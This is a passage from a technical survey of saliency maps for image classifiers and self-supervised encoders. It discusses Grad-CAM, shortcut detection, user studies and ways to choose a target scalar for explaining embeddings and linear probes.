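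Neither larger size nor pretraining consistently improved the scores. Across 90 comparisons within families of networks, the largest network scored best in 11, smaller ones matched or beat it in 31, and the other 48 showed no significant difference. Pretrained networks scored higher in 15 of 60 comparisons, and networks trained from scratch matched or beat them in another 15.

The choice of layer may explain some of the transformer results. Cedro and Chlebus computed Grad-CAM after the last attention step, where the map carries no information if the classifier reads only the class token. On pet photographs, 31% of the top pixels in these maps fell inside the mask, compared with about 30% of random pixels.

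On chest X-rays with a pneumothorax (collapsed lung), networks reached an AUC of up to 0.87, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but only 1% to 3% of the top pixels in their saliency maps fell inside the area that experts had marked. Cedro and Chlebus suggest that the networks may rely on cues elsewhere in the image. That is possible, but the marked areas cover only 1.4% of the image on average. A single cell of a 7 by 7 Grad-CAM grid covers 2%, so even a correct map could not fit inside most of the marked areas.

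### Maps and wrong diagnoses

Saliency maps for chest X-rays can also be compared with radiologists' markings. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained a DenseNet-121 and a vision transformer on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), then tested both on X-rays from the NIH, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. For an earlier study, radiologists had marked the most representative point of 520 findings at Stanford. That study had already found that saliency maps locate findings less accurately than radiologists do. The radiologists' points fell inside the reference outline 88.8% of the time, compared with 57.5% for Grad-CAM's peak on the DenseNet and 38.1% on the transformer.

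The DenseNet has the CAM design, so errors in Grad-CAM's channel weights cannot explain the misses. The network may have used evidence outside the outline, or the evidence in a cell may have come from pixels elsewhere. The size of the finding probably matters too. At the NIH, Grad-CAM located 96.4% of enlarged hearts, but in Hanoi it located only 5.3% of cases of pleural thickening, which affects the lining of the lungs.

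Chapagai and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether a map can warn a doctor that a diagnosis is wrong. Between 47% and 66% of the findings that the networks flagged were false positives, depending on the network and site. For each map, they divided the share of its energy inside the chest by the share of the image that the chest covers. They then measured how well this ratio separated correct flags from wrong ones compared with the network's own confidence, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

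| Site | DenseNet, map | DenseNet, confidence | Transformer, map | Transformer, confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.484 | 0.646 | 0.524 | 0.660 |
| Hanoi | 0.618 | 0.685 | 0.522 | within 0.646–0.685 |

At Stanford, the maps of both networks were no better than guessing. In Hanoi, the DenseNet's maps were informative, but they did not help an error detector calibrated at the NIH. At the NIH, flags with more concentrated maps were slightly more often wrong at a given level of confidence, so the detector learned to treat concentrated maps as a sign of error. In Hanoi, such flags were less often wrong, and adding the map lowered the detector's score by 0.023. Across all sites and both networks, the researchers could rule out that adding the map improved the score by more than 0.011.

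Their explanation is that a confident false positive comes from strong evidence, which lies in the chest just as it does for a true positive. A map can therefore be entirely faithful and still not reveal the error. But the test was coarse because it used the same region for every finding. Fewer than 3% of the DenseNet's flags had maps less concentrated on the chest than an evenly spread map. A doctor might notice a highlight on the wrong part of the lung, which this ratio cannot detect, but no doctors read the maps in the study.

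### The tag on the horse photographs

The best-known success of saliency maps is in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019), which used a standard collection of 9,963 photographs to compare a neural network with an older kind of classifier based on Fisher vectors. Both recognised horses well. Layer-wise relevance propagation highlighted the horse and rider for the neural network, but for the Fisher vector classifier it highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a tag naming their source.

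The researchers then cut the tag out of the images, which greatly weakened the older classifier's "horse" decision but left the neural network's almost unchanged. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the older classifier's answer changed from "car" to "horse".

They also found that the neural network recognised aeroplanes partly by the padding added at the borders to make the images square. They had missed this shortcut when they inspected maps for all 20 classes by eye, but noticed it when a program grouped the maps by similarity and the aeroplane maps fell into distinct clusters. Changing the padding strongly affected the output. Grouping maps makes it feasible to check a whole dataset, but as *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) points out, a person still has to decide whether an unusual cluster reflects a shortcut or a valid strategy.

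### Whether the tag would have stood out anyway

A recent experiment challenges the usual reading of the horse example. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the same 9,600 photographs. In the first version, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark. In the second, half of the dogs and half of the cats had one, so the watermark carried no information about the class. The third had no watermarks.

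The first group of networks did use the watermark. Their AUC was 0.92 when test images had the same pattern and 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs. If maps show what a network has learned, these networks' maps should highlight the watermark much more than the others' do. To test this, Clark and colleagues divided the average score inside the watermarked area by the average over the whole image. The presence of a watermark in the test image explained more than 45% of the variation in this ratio, while the network's training explained at most 3%. All five methods they tested, which included Integrated Gradients and two forms of layer-wise relevance propagation but not Grad-CAM, highlighted the watermark even for networks trained without it.

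Part of the disagreement is about what a map should show. Clark and colleagues count a feature as important only if it is statistically associated with the label, but a network's output can depend on a feature that has no such association. The AUC of the networks trained without watermarks fell from 0.90 to 0.87 when half the test images had one. The watermark therefore affected their outputs, and a map that highlights it may be faithful. Networks trained with the uninformative watermark had nearly the same AUC with and without it. They may have ignored it or used it to correct for what it covered.

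The comparison also used absolute values. Sundararajan and Taly showed for the randomisation tests that taking absolute values can hide what training changes. Clark and colleagues found that the watermark received much less importance when small numbers encoded bright pixels, which suggests that multiplying by the input is part of the cause.

These points answer the charge that the maps are simply wrong, but a highlighted tag is still not enough to infer a shortcut. In the horse example, the neural network's maps of similar photographs did not highlight the tag, so the tag's prominence alone does not explain why other maps did. Even so, only editing the images established the shortcut.

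### Planted shortcuts

Researchers can also plant a shortcut and check whether maps reveal it. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) placed every bird in their training images on a sky background and every dog in a bamboo forest. The trained network sorted pictures of sky and bamboo without animals with 97% accuracy, so it had clearly learned the backgrounds. The maps from all 15 methods reflected this, with a structural similarity of between 0.78 and 0.98 to a reference based on the map of the background alone.

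Such tests favour the maps because the researchers know where to look and the signal is in the picture. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a network that learned to recognise sheep by a red patch and often mistook sheep without the patch for cows. A Grad-CAM map of one of these errors could not show the patch because the image didn't contain it. The researchers found the patch by tracing the prediction back to the training images that had most influenced it.

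If a signal always appears in the same place, a saliency map can highlight that place even when the signal is missing. In an exercise from *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a network learned to rely on a marker in one corner, and its accuracy was 98% with the marker and 63% without it. Grad-CAM's peak fell in that corner for every marked image and 92% of unmarked ones. The plain gradient's peak fell there for 96% of marked images and 56% of unmarked ones. A highlight on the empty corner may be correct, because the marker's absence can also be evidence about the class.

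In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied cases where the user does not know about the signal. They planted a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background in one class of hand X-rays, knee X-rays or dog photographs. They counted a network as relying on the signal if adding it to images of other classes changed the prediction to the linked class more than 85% of the time, and as normal if this happened at most 10% of the time. The table shows the structural similarity of the maps for the tag on hand X-rays.

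| Comparison | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tagged image, network relies on the tag: similarity to a map of the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Tagged image, normal network: similarity to a map of the tag alone | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Untagged image: similarity between the two networks' maps | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

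The first row shows that the maps reveal the tag when it is in the image. The second row shows that they also highlight the tag for a network that ignores it, which agrees with Clark and colleagues' result. On the dog photographs, the plain gradient map was slightly closer to the tag for the normal network (0.76) than for the one that relied on the tag (0.71). The methods did worse on the blurred background, which they could not reliably identify even when the researchers knew about it.

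The last row represents a user who has only untagged images. Adebayo and colleagues regard high similarity, as with guided backpropagation, as a sign that the defect would stay hidden. On their scale, the values for the other three methods indicate weak similarity, so those maps did differ between the networks. But a user normally has only one network and therefore no second map for comparison. Even with two maps, a difference between them would not point to a tag that is in neither image.

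*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, more optimistically, that some explanation methods may be able to detect unknown signals. It proposes a score for comparing how well different types of explanation do this.

### What people conclude from maps

Adebayo and colleagues ran user studies alongside both experiments. In the 2020 study, 54 people played the part of quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw photographs of dogs with the network's predictions and maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the network for sale. The table gives the median ratings.

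| Network | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Relies on the background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained with wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Most participants noticed that the second network's maps did not highlight what they expected, yet some still recommended the network. Participants rejected the third network more firmly, mainly because its predictions were wrong.

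The 2022 study had 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. The researchers warned one group about possible spurious signals but not the other. Some participants saw SmoothGrad maps, some saw other kinds of explanation, and a control group saw only predictions. For the network with a shortcut, the median rating was 4 in the control group and 3 among people who saw SmoothGrad maps, whether or not they had been warned. The maps made people somewhat more doubtful but did not lead them to reject the network. The only participants who rejected it, with a median rating of 2, were those who had been warned and saw scores for named concepts, one of which was the spurious signal.

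Two user studies from 2026 measure how clear or convincing saliency maps are rather than how faithful they are. In *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026), 200 people looked at heatmaps and said which class the model was focusing on. A correction to the maps improved their answers and raised their confidence and trust. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) asked 65 graduate students with computer vision experience whether plain gradient maps gave enough information to understand a decision and whether they trusted the classification. These measures are useful, but a convincing map of a flawed network can do harm. Chapagai and colleagues cite a randomised study of clinicians in which showing explanations did not offset the damage done by a systematically biased model.

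### Testing what a map suggests

A highlighted region is best treated as a hypothesis about what the network uses, to be tested by changing the suspected feature. Lapuschkin and colleagues removed the tag from images of horses and added it to an image of a car. The two tests complement each other. Removing the tag may have no effect even if the network uses it, because another cue can stand in for it, as in the max example. Adding the tag to images of other classes avoids this problem, since those images lack the other cues for "horse".

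An edit can also change the output by making the image look unnatural. An equally large edit elsewhere in the image shows how much of the effect comes from the editing itself. Varying one property at a time also helps, because a map that highlights the background does not show whether the network uses the scenery or the blur.

*Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) automates part of this by removing a vision transformer's tokens one at a time and recording the effect. On ImageNet, networks with the same architecture relied on spurious cues to very different degrees depending on how they were trained. Removing one token at a time can miss a cue spread over several tokens.

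If nobody suspects a particular feature, testing the network on data from another source may reveal more than looking at maps. The textbook's network was 35 percentage points less accurate on images without the marker, and anyone with such images could have found this without a map. They could not have identified the responsible feature from the drop alone, but a map that kept highlighting the same corner would have given them a region to edit.

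## Explaining an embedding without labels: which number to differentiate

Most of the maps discussed so far explain a class score. For an encoder without a head, the user first has to turn the embedding into a single number, and the choice of number determines what the map explains. In the table, f(x) is the embedding of image x, and f(x)·f(x′) is the inner product of two embeddings, calculated by multiplying matching coordinates and adding the results.

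| Target scalar | What its map explains |
|---|---|
| One coordinate of f(x) | What affects that coordinate |
| f(x)·f(x′), with f(x) fixed and x′ varying | What contributes to the embedding as a whole |
| Similarity to a reference set, minus similarity to a contrasting set | What makes the image resemble the first set more than the second |
| The contrastive training loss | What distinguishes a pair of crops from the other images in the batch |

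People who have labels can also train a probe and explain its logit.

### A single coordinate

Rotating all embeddings in the same way preserves their lengths and the angles between them, so a search for similar images returns the same results. But the individual coordinates change. If an encoder returns (x₁, x₂), the gradient of its first coordinate is (1, 0). After a rotation by 45 degrees, the first coordinate can be (x₁ + x₂)/√2, with gradient (0.71, 0.71). A pooled ReLU layer returns no negative values, and most rotations would produce some. The axes of a real encoder are therefore not completely arbitrary, but this does not give any coordinate a meaning.

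Crabbé and van der Schaar tested disentangled variational autoencoders, which learn to compress and rebuild images. Extra terms in the training loss push each coordinate of the embedding to capture a separate property, such as a shape's position or size. The researchers trained 120 of these networks on handwritten digits and 120 on pictures of simple shapes. Even in the networks whose coordinates had the most distinct saliency maps, a coordinate could respond to one image but not to a similar one, and the maps of several coordinates often highlighted the same part of an image.

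Stronger disentanglement did not reliably make the maps of different coordinates less alike. As it increased, the maps became slightly less alike on the digits (a rank correlation of −0.15) and more alike on the shapes (0.43). A shape's edges reveal both its position and its size, as Crabbé and van der Schaar point out, so two coordinates with different meanings can have the same map.

### The inner product of an embedding with itself

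To avoid choosing a coordinate, Crabbé and van der Schaar combine all of them. They start with a classifier and add up the maps of all the classes, weighting each map by the probability of its class. This seems to require one map per class, but many attribution methods are linear, which means that the map of a sum of functions is the sum of their maps. If aᵢ(h) is the score that input i gets when the target is h, then

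the sum over j of fⱼ(x) × aᵢ(fⱼ) = aᵢ(g), where g(x′) = the sum over j of fⱼ(x) × fⱼ(x′) = f(x)·f(x′).

One map of g therefore replaces all the separate maps. Crabbé and van der Schaar use the same formula for embeddings, whose coordinates are not probabilities. They argue that the weights still make sense because a coordinate is typically the activation of a unit, so inactive units get no weight and strongly active ones get more. A drawback is that a coordinate equal to zero gets no weight even if that zero distinguishes the image from others.

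The function g has two useful properties. The first follows from completeness. With Integrated Gradients and a baseline b, the scores add up to

g(x) − g(b) = ‖f(x)‖² − f(x)·f(b),

where ‖f(x)‖ is the length of the embedding. If f(x) is (3, 4) and f(b) is (1, 0), the scores add up to 25 − 3 = 22. (The path in the paper's printed formula for Integrated Gradients leads from the image away from the baseline; it should start at the baseline.)

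The second property is that rotating the embedding does not change the map. A rotation R preserves inner products, so Rf(x)·Rf(x′) = f(x)·f(x′), and the function g stays the same. This holds for any attribution method, and it also holds for reflections and for reordering the coordinates.

Crabbé and van der Schaar tested these label-free maps on three encoders: one trained to remove noise from digits, one trained to reconstruct heartbeat recordings, and a SimCLR encoder for small photographs. They replaced the highest-scoring pixels or time steps with baseline values and measured how far the embedding moved. It moved quickly at first and then more slowly. It also moved significantly further than when they replaced random parts of the input. Integrated Gradients did best on all three encoders. For the digits, they also trained a new autoencoder on data with the highest-scoring pixels removed.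 Its error rose more than when they removed random pixels.

This shows that the maps contain some information about what affects the embedding. But the main check is a removal test, which has the usual problem that removing parts of an image produces images unfamiliar to the network. The test also measures the distance between two embeddings, while the maps explain an inner product. Doubling an embedding's length moves it a long way without changing its direction.

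### Embeddings of unit length

The difference between length and direction matters a great deal for the plain gradient. At x′ = x, the gradient of g is

∂g/∂xᵢ = the sum over j of fⱼ(x) × ∂fⱼ/∂xᵢ = ½ × ∂‖f(x)‖²/∂xᵢ.

The map therefore shows which pixels would make the embedding longer or shorter, but not which would change its direction. Many people compare embeddings by cosine similarity, which divides each embedding by its length before taking the inner product. For them, the plain gradient of g explains only the length, which they discard.

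If the encoder itself scales every embedding to length 1, the gradient of g at x′ = x is zero for every pixel. In that case g(x′) is the cosine of the angle between f(x) and f(x′), which reaches its maximum of 1 at x′ = x. The gradient with respect to the feature maps is zero for the same reason, so Grad-CAM is blank too. In practice, rounding errors can leave tiny values, and rescaling the map to the range 0 to 1 can make them look like an ordinary heatmap.

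A blank map here does not mean that the encoder ignores the image. For embeddings of length 1,

g(x′) = 1 − ½‖f(x′) − f(x)‖²,

so moving the embedding by 0.01 lowers g by only 0.00005. SmoothGrad is not a good remedy, because for small noise the gradients on opposite sides of the maximum cancel. Squaring them before averaging prevents this. Another option is to score each pixel by the length of the vector ∂f/∂xᵢ, which measures how fast the embedding moves when the pixel changes. Rotation does not affect this score either, but computing it exactly requires the derivatives of every coordinate.

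Integrated Gradients can still give a map because it uses gradients along the whole path from the baseline to the input, not just at the input. Suppose an encoder with two input features returns a point on a circle of radius 1, at an angle of 20x₁ + 40x₂ degrees. The angle is 0 degrees at the baseline (0, 0) and 60 degrees at the input (1, 1), so g rises from cos 60° = ½ at the baseline to 1 at the input, where its gradient is (0, 0). Integrated Gradients divides this increase of ½ in proportion to how much each feature turns the embedding, so x₁ gets 1/6 and x₂ gets 1/3.

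### Linear changes that a probe would not notice

Suppose we multiply every embedding f(x) by an invertible matrix M. A linear probe that used weights w on the old embeddings can use (M⁻¹)ᵀw on the new ones and produce the same output, so the change doesn't affect what linear probes can compute from the embeddings. However, the inner product becomes f(x)·MᵀMf(x′), which in general equals the old one only if M is a rotation or a reflection.

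For example, let f(x) = (x₁, x₂), with the image at (2, 1) and the baseline at (0, 0). The Integrated Gradients scores of g are (4, 1). Multiplying the second coordinate by 10 changes them to (4, 100), so x₂ now looks far more important than x₁. A probe that computed 3h₁ + 2h₂ from the old coordinates can compute 3h₁ + 0.2h₂ from the new ones, with the same result for every image. This kind of rescaling is common because many people standardise each coordinate before training a probe.

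Whether the change in the map is a mistake depends on how people use the embeddings. If they search for nearest neighbours, multiplying a coordinate by 10 changes which images are close together, so the map should change. If they train linear probes, the change is a mistake, because it reflects a choice of units that doesn't affect what the probes can compute.

One remedy is to use f(x)·C⁻¹f(x′) as the target, where C is the covariance matrix of the embeddings over a dataset. Multiplying the embeddings by M turns C into MCMᵀ, and the extra factors cancel. But this gives equal weight to the directions in which the embeddings vary most and those in which they hardly vary, and some of that slight variation may be noise.

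### Similarity to a reference set

The inner product with itself concerns everything in the embedding at once. In *Contrastive Corpus Attribution for Explaining Representations*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2022) let the user ask something more specific, such as what makes a picture of a dog similar to pictures of cats. The user supplies a reference set, called the corpus, and a contrasting set, called the foil. With s for cosine similarity, the target is

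the average of s(x, c) over the corpus − the average of s(x, v) over the foil.

The foil removes what the corpus shares with images in general. Lin and colleagues usually used 1,500 random training images as the foil, enough to keep the sampling error below 0.05 with 99% probability. They also show that the target equals the inner product of the image's normalised embedding with a fixed vector, the average normalised embedding of the corpus minus that of the foil. The target therefore works like a linear probe with that vector as its weights.

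They tested the maps with insertion and deletion, tracking the probability that a separate linear classifier assigned to the corpus's class. The table shows the results for Integrated Gradients on SimSiam, a self-supervised encoder, using photographs from CIFAR-10. Each cell gives the insertion score (higher is better), then the deletion score (lower is better).

| Target | Image from the corpus's class | Image from another class |
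|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the image itself | 0.403 / 0.249 | 0.061 / 0.079 |
| Similarity to the corpus | 0.355 / 0.249 | 0.094 / 0.066 |
| Corpus minus foil | 0.386 / 0.230 | 0.099 / 0.059 |
| Random order | 0.329 / 0.329 | 0.070 / 0.070 |

When the image belongs to the corpus's class, all three targets do better than random, with small differences between them. For images from another class, the map of the image's similarity to itself does worse than random. This does not make the map unfaithful, because its target does not take the corpus's class into account. On ImageNet, with SimCLR and images from the corpus's class, the full method had a clearer advantage over similarity to the image itself (0.422 against 0.362 for insertion).

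Lin and colleagues say that their target works with plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and masking, but plain gradients can fail in the unit-length case. In a study of how SimCLR responds to altered images, they used each original photograph as its own corpus. The corpus term is then at its maximum for an unaltered photograph, so a plain gradient would show only the effect of the foil. They used RISE, which masks the image at random and does not have this problem.

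With CLIP, the corpus can be a caption. Lin and colleagues compared "This is a photo of a P", where P names an object, with captions that name other things. In the same photograph, the maps highlighted a bicycle or a car depending on the caption. Maps of the image's similarity to itself were mostly scattered. These are a few selected examples, but they show why a specific target is easier to interpret.

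Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot explain a corpus the encoder has learned nothing about. A user may not notice this, because any two sets of images have different averages and will therefore produce a map. The choice of foil also matters. If the corpus contains wolves in snow and the foil contains random photographs, the target mixes wolves with snow. A foil of huskies in snow would separate the two better.

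### The contrastive loss, and maps used in training

For a contrastive encoder, the training loss may seem the natural choice because it is already a single number. In *Learning Common Rationale to Improve Self-Supervised Representation for Fine-Grained Visual Recognition Problems*, Shu, van den Hengel and Liu (2023) put it into the Grad-CAM formula in place of a classification loss. If z is the embedding of one crop, z⁺ that of another crop of the same image, and zᵢ those of all the candidates, including z⁺, the loss is

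−log [exp(z·z⁺/t) / the sum over i of exp(z·zᵢ/t)],

where the temperature t controls how much the closest candidates dominate. This loss falls as the match improves, so the gradient needs a minus sign, which the printed Grad-CAM formula lacks. Without it, the ReLU would keep the regions that make the match worse.

The map depends on the other images in the comparison. Suppose the first coordinate of the embedding represents a dog, the second represents grass, and z⁺ is (1, 1), ignoring the scaling to unit length. With one other image, with embedding z⁻, the gradient of the negative loss with respect to z is proportional to z⁺ − z⁻. Suppose also that the encoder and both crops stay the same and only the other image changes. If it shows grass without a dog, z⁻ is (0, 1) and the gradient points along (1, 0), the dog coordinate. If it shows a dog on a road, z⁻ is (1, 0) and the gradient points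 along (0, 1), the grass coordinate.

*CNN Explainability with Multivector Tucker Saliency Maps for Self-Supervised Models* (Bouayed, Deslauriers-Gauthier and colleagues, 2024) excludes such maps from its comparisons because they depend on the batch size and the image transformations. That is a good reason not to use them as a general description of an encoder, but they are still suitable for studying how a network solved a particular matching task during training. Shu and colleagues found that two self-supervised methods often used the background in pictures of birds, cars and aircraft. They trained a small extra layer to predict the maps and used its predictions to weight positions during pooling. Accuracy at retrieving birds of the same species rose from 42.72% to 49.69%.

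Selvaraju, Desai and colleagues, in *CASTing Your Model*, used maps to change the encoder itself. Their method, CAST, works as follows:

1. An unsupervised program marks the main objects in each image.
2. The training program takes two crops that each contain at least a fifth of the marked area, and blanks out the background in the second.
3. It computes a Grad-CAM map on the first crop, with the inner product of the two embeddings as the target, not the loss.
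4. It adds a penalty to the training loss when the map does not match the marked objects.

Selvaraju and colleagues applied CAST to MoCo, a contrastive encoder, and trained it on photographs of complex scenes. They also tested the new cropping rule without the penalty. The table shows both the average overlap between the maps and the marked objects and the accuracy on the Backgrounds Challenge, a test that uses objects cut out of photographs and set against different backgrounds.

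| Training | Map overlap | Accuracy, random background | Accuracy, black background |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo | 0.24 | 30.44% | 30.42% |
| New cropping only | 0.24 | 39.14% | 33.73% |
| CAST | 0.41 | 39.93% | 43.26% |

The greater overlap alone proves little, because CAST trains the network to produce it, and Heo and colleagues showed that training can change a map without changing the evidence the network uses. The accuracy figures are better evidence because they come from a test that changes the images. Cropping alone made the classifier much more robust to random backgrounds but left the map overlap at 0.24, so the overlap was a poor guide to how much the classifier relied on the background. However, the maps explained how the network matched crops rather than how it classified images.

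### Maps with no target at all

Some methods avoid the choice of target by using only the activations. *LaFAM* (Karjauv and Albayrak, 2024) averages all the feature maps of a late layer, then rescales and enlarges the result. Eigen-CAM (Muhammad and Yeasin, 2020) uses a weighted sum of the feature maps instead. It arranges the activations in a matrix with a row for each position and a column for each channel, applies singular value decomposition, and takes the channel weights from the strongest component.

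These methods are closer to the inner product than they may seem. Suppose an encoder ends in global average pooling, so that fₖ is the average of feature map Aₖ over Z positions. The Grad-CAM map of g is then

L(p) = (1/Z) × the sum over k of fₖ(x) × Aₖ(p),

and its cells add up to ‖f(x)‖². Each channel's weight is simply its average activation, so nobody needs to compute a gradient. Eigen-CAM takes the same idea further. One can start with an even map, weight each channel by how well it matches that map, and add up the weighted channels. With nonnegative activations, the first round gives the Grad-CAM map of g, apart from its scale, and repeating the procedure leads to the Eigen-CAM map. Maps without a target thus have an implicit one, roughly the length of the embedding.

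Bouayed and colleagues argue that Eigen-CAM loses spatial relationships when it flattens the grid of positions into a single list. Their Tucker saliency maps use the strongest channel pattern from a decomposition that keeps height, width and channels separate. A multivector version adds the maps of the weaker patterns, each in proportion to its strength. Both versions use absolute values.

Their explanation for the improvement fails for the decomposition they define, which is full-size and keeps every height and width pattern. Separating height from width then only rotates the rows of Eigen-CAM's table, which leaves the channel patterns unchanged. The strongest channel pattern is therefore the same as Eigen-CAM's, apart from an arbitrary sign. Any improvement must come from something else, such as the absolute values, or from a smaller decomposition than the one they describe.

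Bouayed and colleagues multiplied each image by its map, embedded the result and compared it with the original embedding. On five self-supervised encoders, the Tucker maps reduced the squared error by 32% to 73% compared with Eigen-CAM, and the multivector version reduced it further on four of them. This test favours maps that highlight more of the image, which they say the Tucker maps do, and a map with a value of 1 everywhere would score perfectly. Their other removal measures use a separate classifier, so they test whether the map keeps the information that classifier uses, which may differ from what the encoder used.

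Karjauv and Albayrak mainly tested localisation. They also measured how concentrated the maps are, but did not run a removal test. On ImageNet photographs, LaFAM's highest point fell on the object in 92.1% of cases for SimCLR and 89.9% for SwAV, another self-supervised encoder. For a supervised ResNet-50, the figures were 90.7% for LaFAM and 94.0% for Grad-CAM. A method that ignores the class can do well on this test partly because the researchers kept only images with one annotated class. When the classifier predicted the wrong object, LaFAM highlighted the right one. The researchers suggest that Grad-CAM can be misleading in such cases, although a map that highlights the wrong object may accurately show why the classifier made its mistake.

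### Active or used

A region can activate an encoder strongly without affecting any task that uses the embedding. Suppose the activations at two positions are (10, 0) in one channel and (0, 1) in a second. LaFAM gives (5, 0.5), the Grad-CAM map of g gives (25, 0.25), and Eigen-CAM gives (10, 0). If a probe reads only the second channel, all its evidence comes from the second position, which is dim in the first two maps and blank in the third.

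The maps describe the encoder correctly, since the first position does contribute most to the length of the embedding, but they cannot show what a later classifier uses. Gur, Ali and Wolf (2021), in *Visualization of Supervised and Self-Supervised Neural Networks via Attribution Guided Factorization*, describe a similar problem in classifiers, which they call saliency bias. Strongly active regions dominate the map and hide the evidence for other classes.

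The same limit applies to a comparison by Bouayed and colleagues. For a photograph of a gymnast, their maps of self-supervised encoders also highlighted the crowd, while their maps of classifiers mostly did not. They suggest that the crowd helps a contrastive encoder tell the photograph from others. This is plausible, but the maps would look the same if the crowd activated many channels without helping the encoder distinguish the photograph. Replacing the crowd and measuring whether the two crops still match would test their explanation.

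### Masking instead of differentiating

RELAX, which Wickstrøm and colleagues introduced in 2021, explains embeddings without gradients. It covers random parts of the image many times and measures the cosine similarity between each masked image's embedding and the original embedding. A location scores highly if the similarity tends to stay high when that location is visible. The plain gradient of this similarity is zero at every pixel of the original image, but RELAX still works because its masks change the image substantially.

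Møller, Igel and colleagues (2024) compared RELAX with maps of the inner product in *Finding NEM-U*. Two of them had also worked on RELAX. In the table, localisation is the share of top-scoring pixels that fall inside the annotated boxes. Monotonicity tests whether the pixel scores for an embedding also predict how those pixels affect a classifier that uses the embedding.

| Method | Localisation, SimCLR | Localisation, DINO | Monotonicity | Seconds per image |
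|---|---|---|---|---|
| RELAX | 0.709 | 0.761 | 0.463 | 2.048 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.530 | 0.576 | 0.512 | 0.072 |
| Plain gradient | 0.508 | 0.565 | 0.400 | 0.007 |

RELAX is much better at finding objects, but Integrated Gradients does better on monotonicity. The localisation scores partly reflect how smooth the maps are, since RELAX uses large masks while the gradient methods score individual pixels. The plain gradient comes last on all three quality measures. Its graininess may explain some of this, as may the fact that it shows only changes in the embedding's length.

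Møller and colleagues also trained a second network, NEM-U, to produce a small mask that preserves the embedding's direction. It takes only 0.002 seconds per image, but its masks for the same encoder depend on which photographs NEM-U was trained on.

Their results also show how redundant images can be. For SimCLR on images of everyday scenes, the masks kept 6% of the image on average. The embedding of that part had a cosine similarity of 0.82 to the full image's embedding, while the embedding of the discarded 94% had a similarity of 0.96. As in the max example, a highlighted part can be nearly enough to reproduce the output even though removing it changes the output very little.

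## Explaining an encoder through a classifier trained on it

The most common way to get a target scalar from an encoder is to train a linear probe on its frozen embeddings and explain the probe's logit for a class. Probes were originally used to measure how well a linear classifier can separate the classes at each layer of a network, without affecting the network's training (*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, 2016).

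All the methods for explaining class scores apply to a probe's logit, but the map then describes the encoder and the probe together.

### What the probe contributes to the map

With weights w and a constant b, the probe's logit is y = w·f(x) + b. The chain rule gives the score of pixel i in a plain gradient map:

∂y/∂xᵢ = the sum over j of wⱼ × ∂fⱼ/∂xᵢ = w·(∂f/∂xᵢ).

The vector ∂f/∂xᵢ depends only on the encoder and gives the speed and direction in which the embedding moves when pixel xᵢ changes. The probe reduces this vector to one number by projecting it onto w. If the embedding moves at right angles to w, the pixel scores zero, regardless of the speed.

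Suppose one pixel moves the embedding by (3, 0) per unit of change and another moves it by (0, 4). A probe with weights (1, 0) gives the two pixels scores of 3 and 0, a probe with weights (0, 1) gives 0 and 4, and a probe with weights (4, 3) gives 12 to both. Which pixel scores higher therefore depends on the probe, even though the encoder is the same each time. Grad-CAM maps also depend on the probe if the encoder ends in global average pooling, because the feature maps come from the encoder but the channel weights all come from the probe.

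Saliency maps for every class of a linear probe still leave out most of the embedding. *Loss-Invariant Projections as Passive Probes of Learned Representations* (Chandrasekhar and Melnyk, 2026) splits an embedding into the part that affects a linear layer's output and the part that the layer maps to zero. A probe with ten classes uses at most ten directions of a 2,048-dimensional embedding, so at least 2,038 directions affect none of its maps.

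The part of an embedding that a classifier ignores can be useful for other tasks. *Understanding and Improving the Role of Projection Head in Self-Supervised Learning* (2022) examined a linear layer placed on top of the encoder during contrastive training. The part of the embedding that this layer ignores was better for classification than the layer's output on every dataset tested except ImageNet.

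### Weights that cancel interference

A probe's weights may not point in the direction the encoder uses to represent the class. Suppose the first coordinate of an embedding records a class signal plus the lighting on the object, and the second records the brightness of the sky, which matches the lighting in all the training photographs. The best weights are (1, −1), because they cancel the lighting. The probe's map then gives the sky negative scores, although the sky's brightness alone does not help predict the class. Displaying absolute values hides the sign and makes the sky look like evidence.

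*Learning how to explain neural networks* (2017) calls such a weight vector a filter, and shows that its direction depends largely on the interference it has to cancel. The alternative is the pattern, v, which is the average embedding of images with the class minus the average of those without it. According to *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026), the two are related by

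w ∝ C⁻¹v,

where C is the covariance matrix of the embeddings. In the example, v is (1, 0). A map of v·f(x) shows what moves the embedding towards the class, while a map of w·f(x) shows what the probe's decision depends on. Lin and colleagues' comparison of a corpus with a foil is close to the first of these, because its weights are also a difference between averages.

In real networks, a class's weight vector can point in a quite different direction from the embeddings of that class. Boubekki and Clemmensen (2026), in *Post-hoc Self-explanation of CNNs*, measured the angle between them in ResNet-34 classifiers. The average cosine was about 0.5 on three image collections, compared with 0.79 to 0.93 between the centre of each class's embeddings and the embeddings themselves. Replacing the linear layer with a classifier that picks the nearest of five centres per class changed the test accuracy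 by at most half a percentage point. Two classifiers on the same encoder can therefore be about equally accurate while using quite different directions.

### How to Probe

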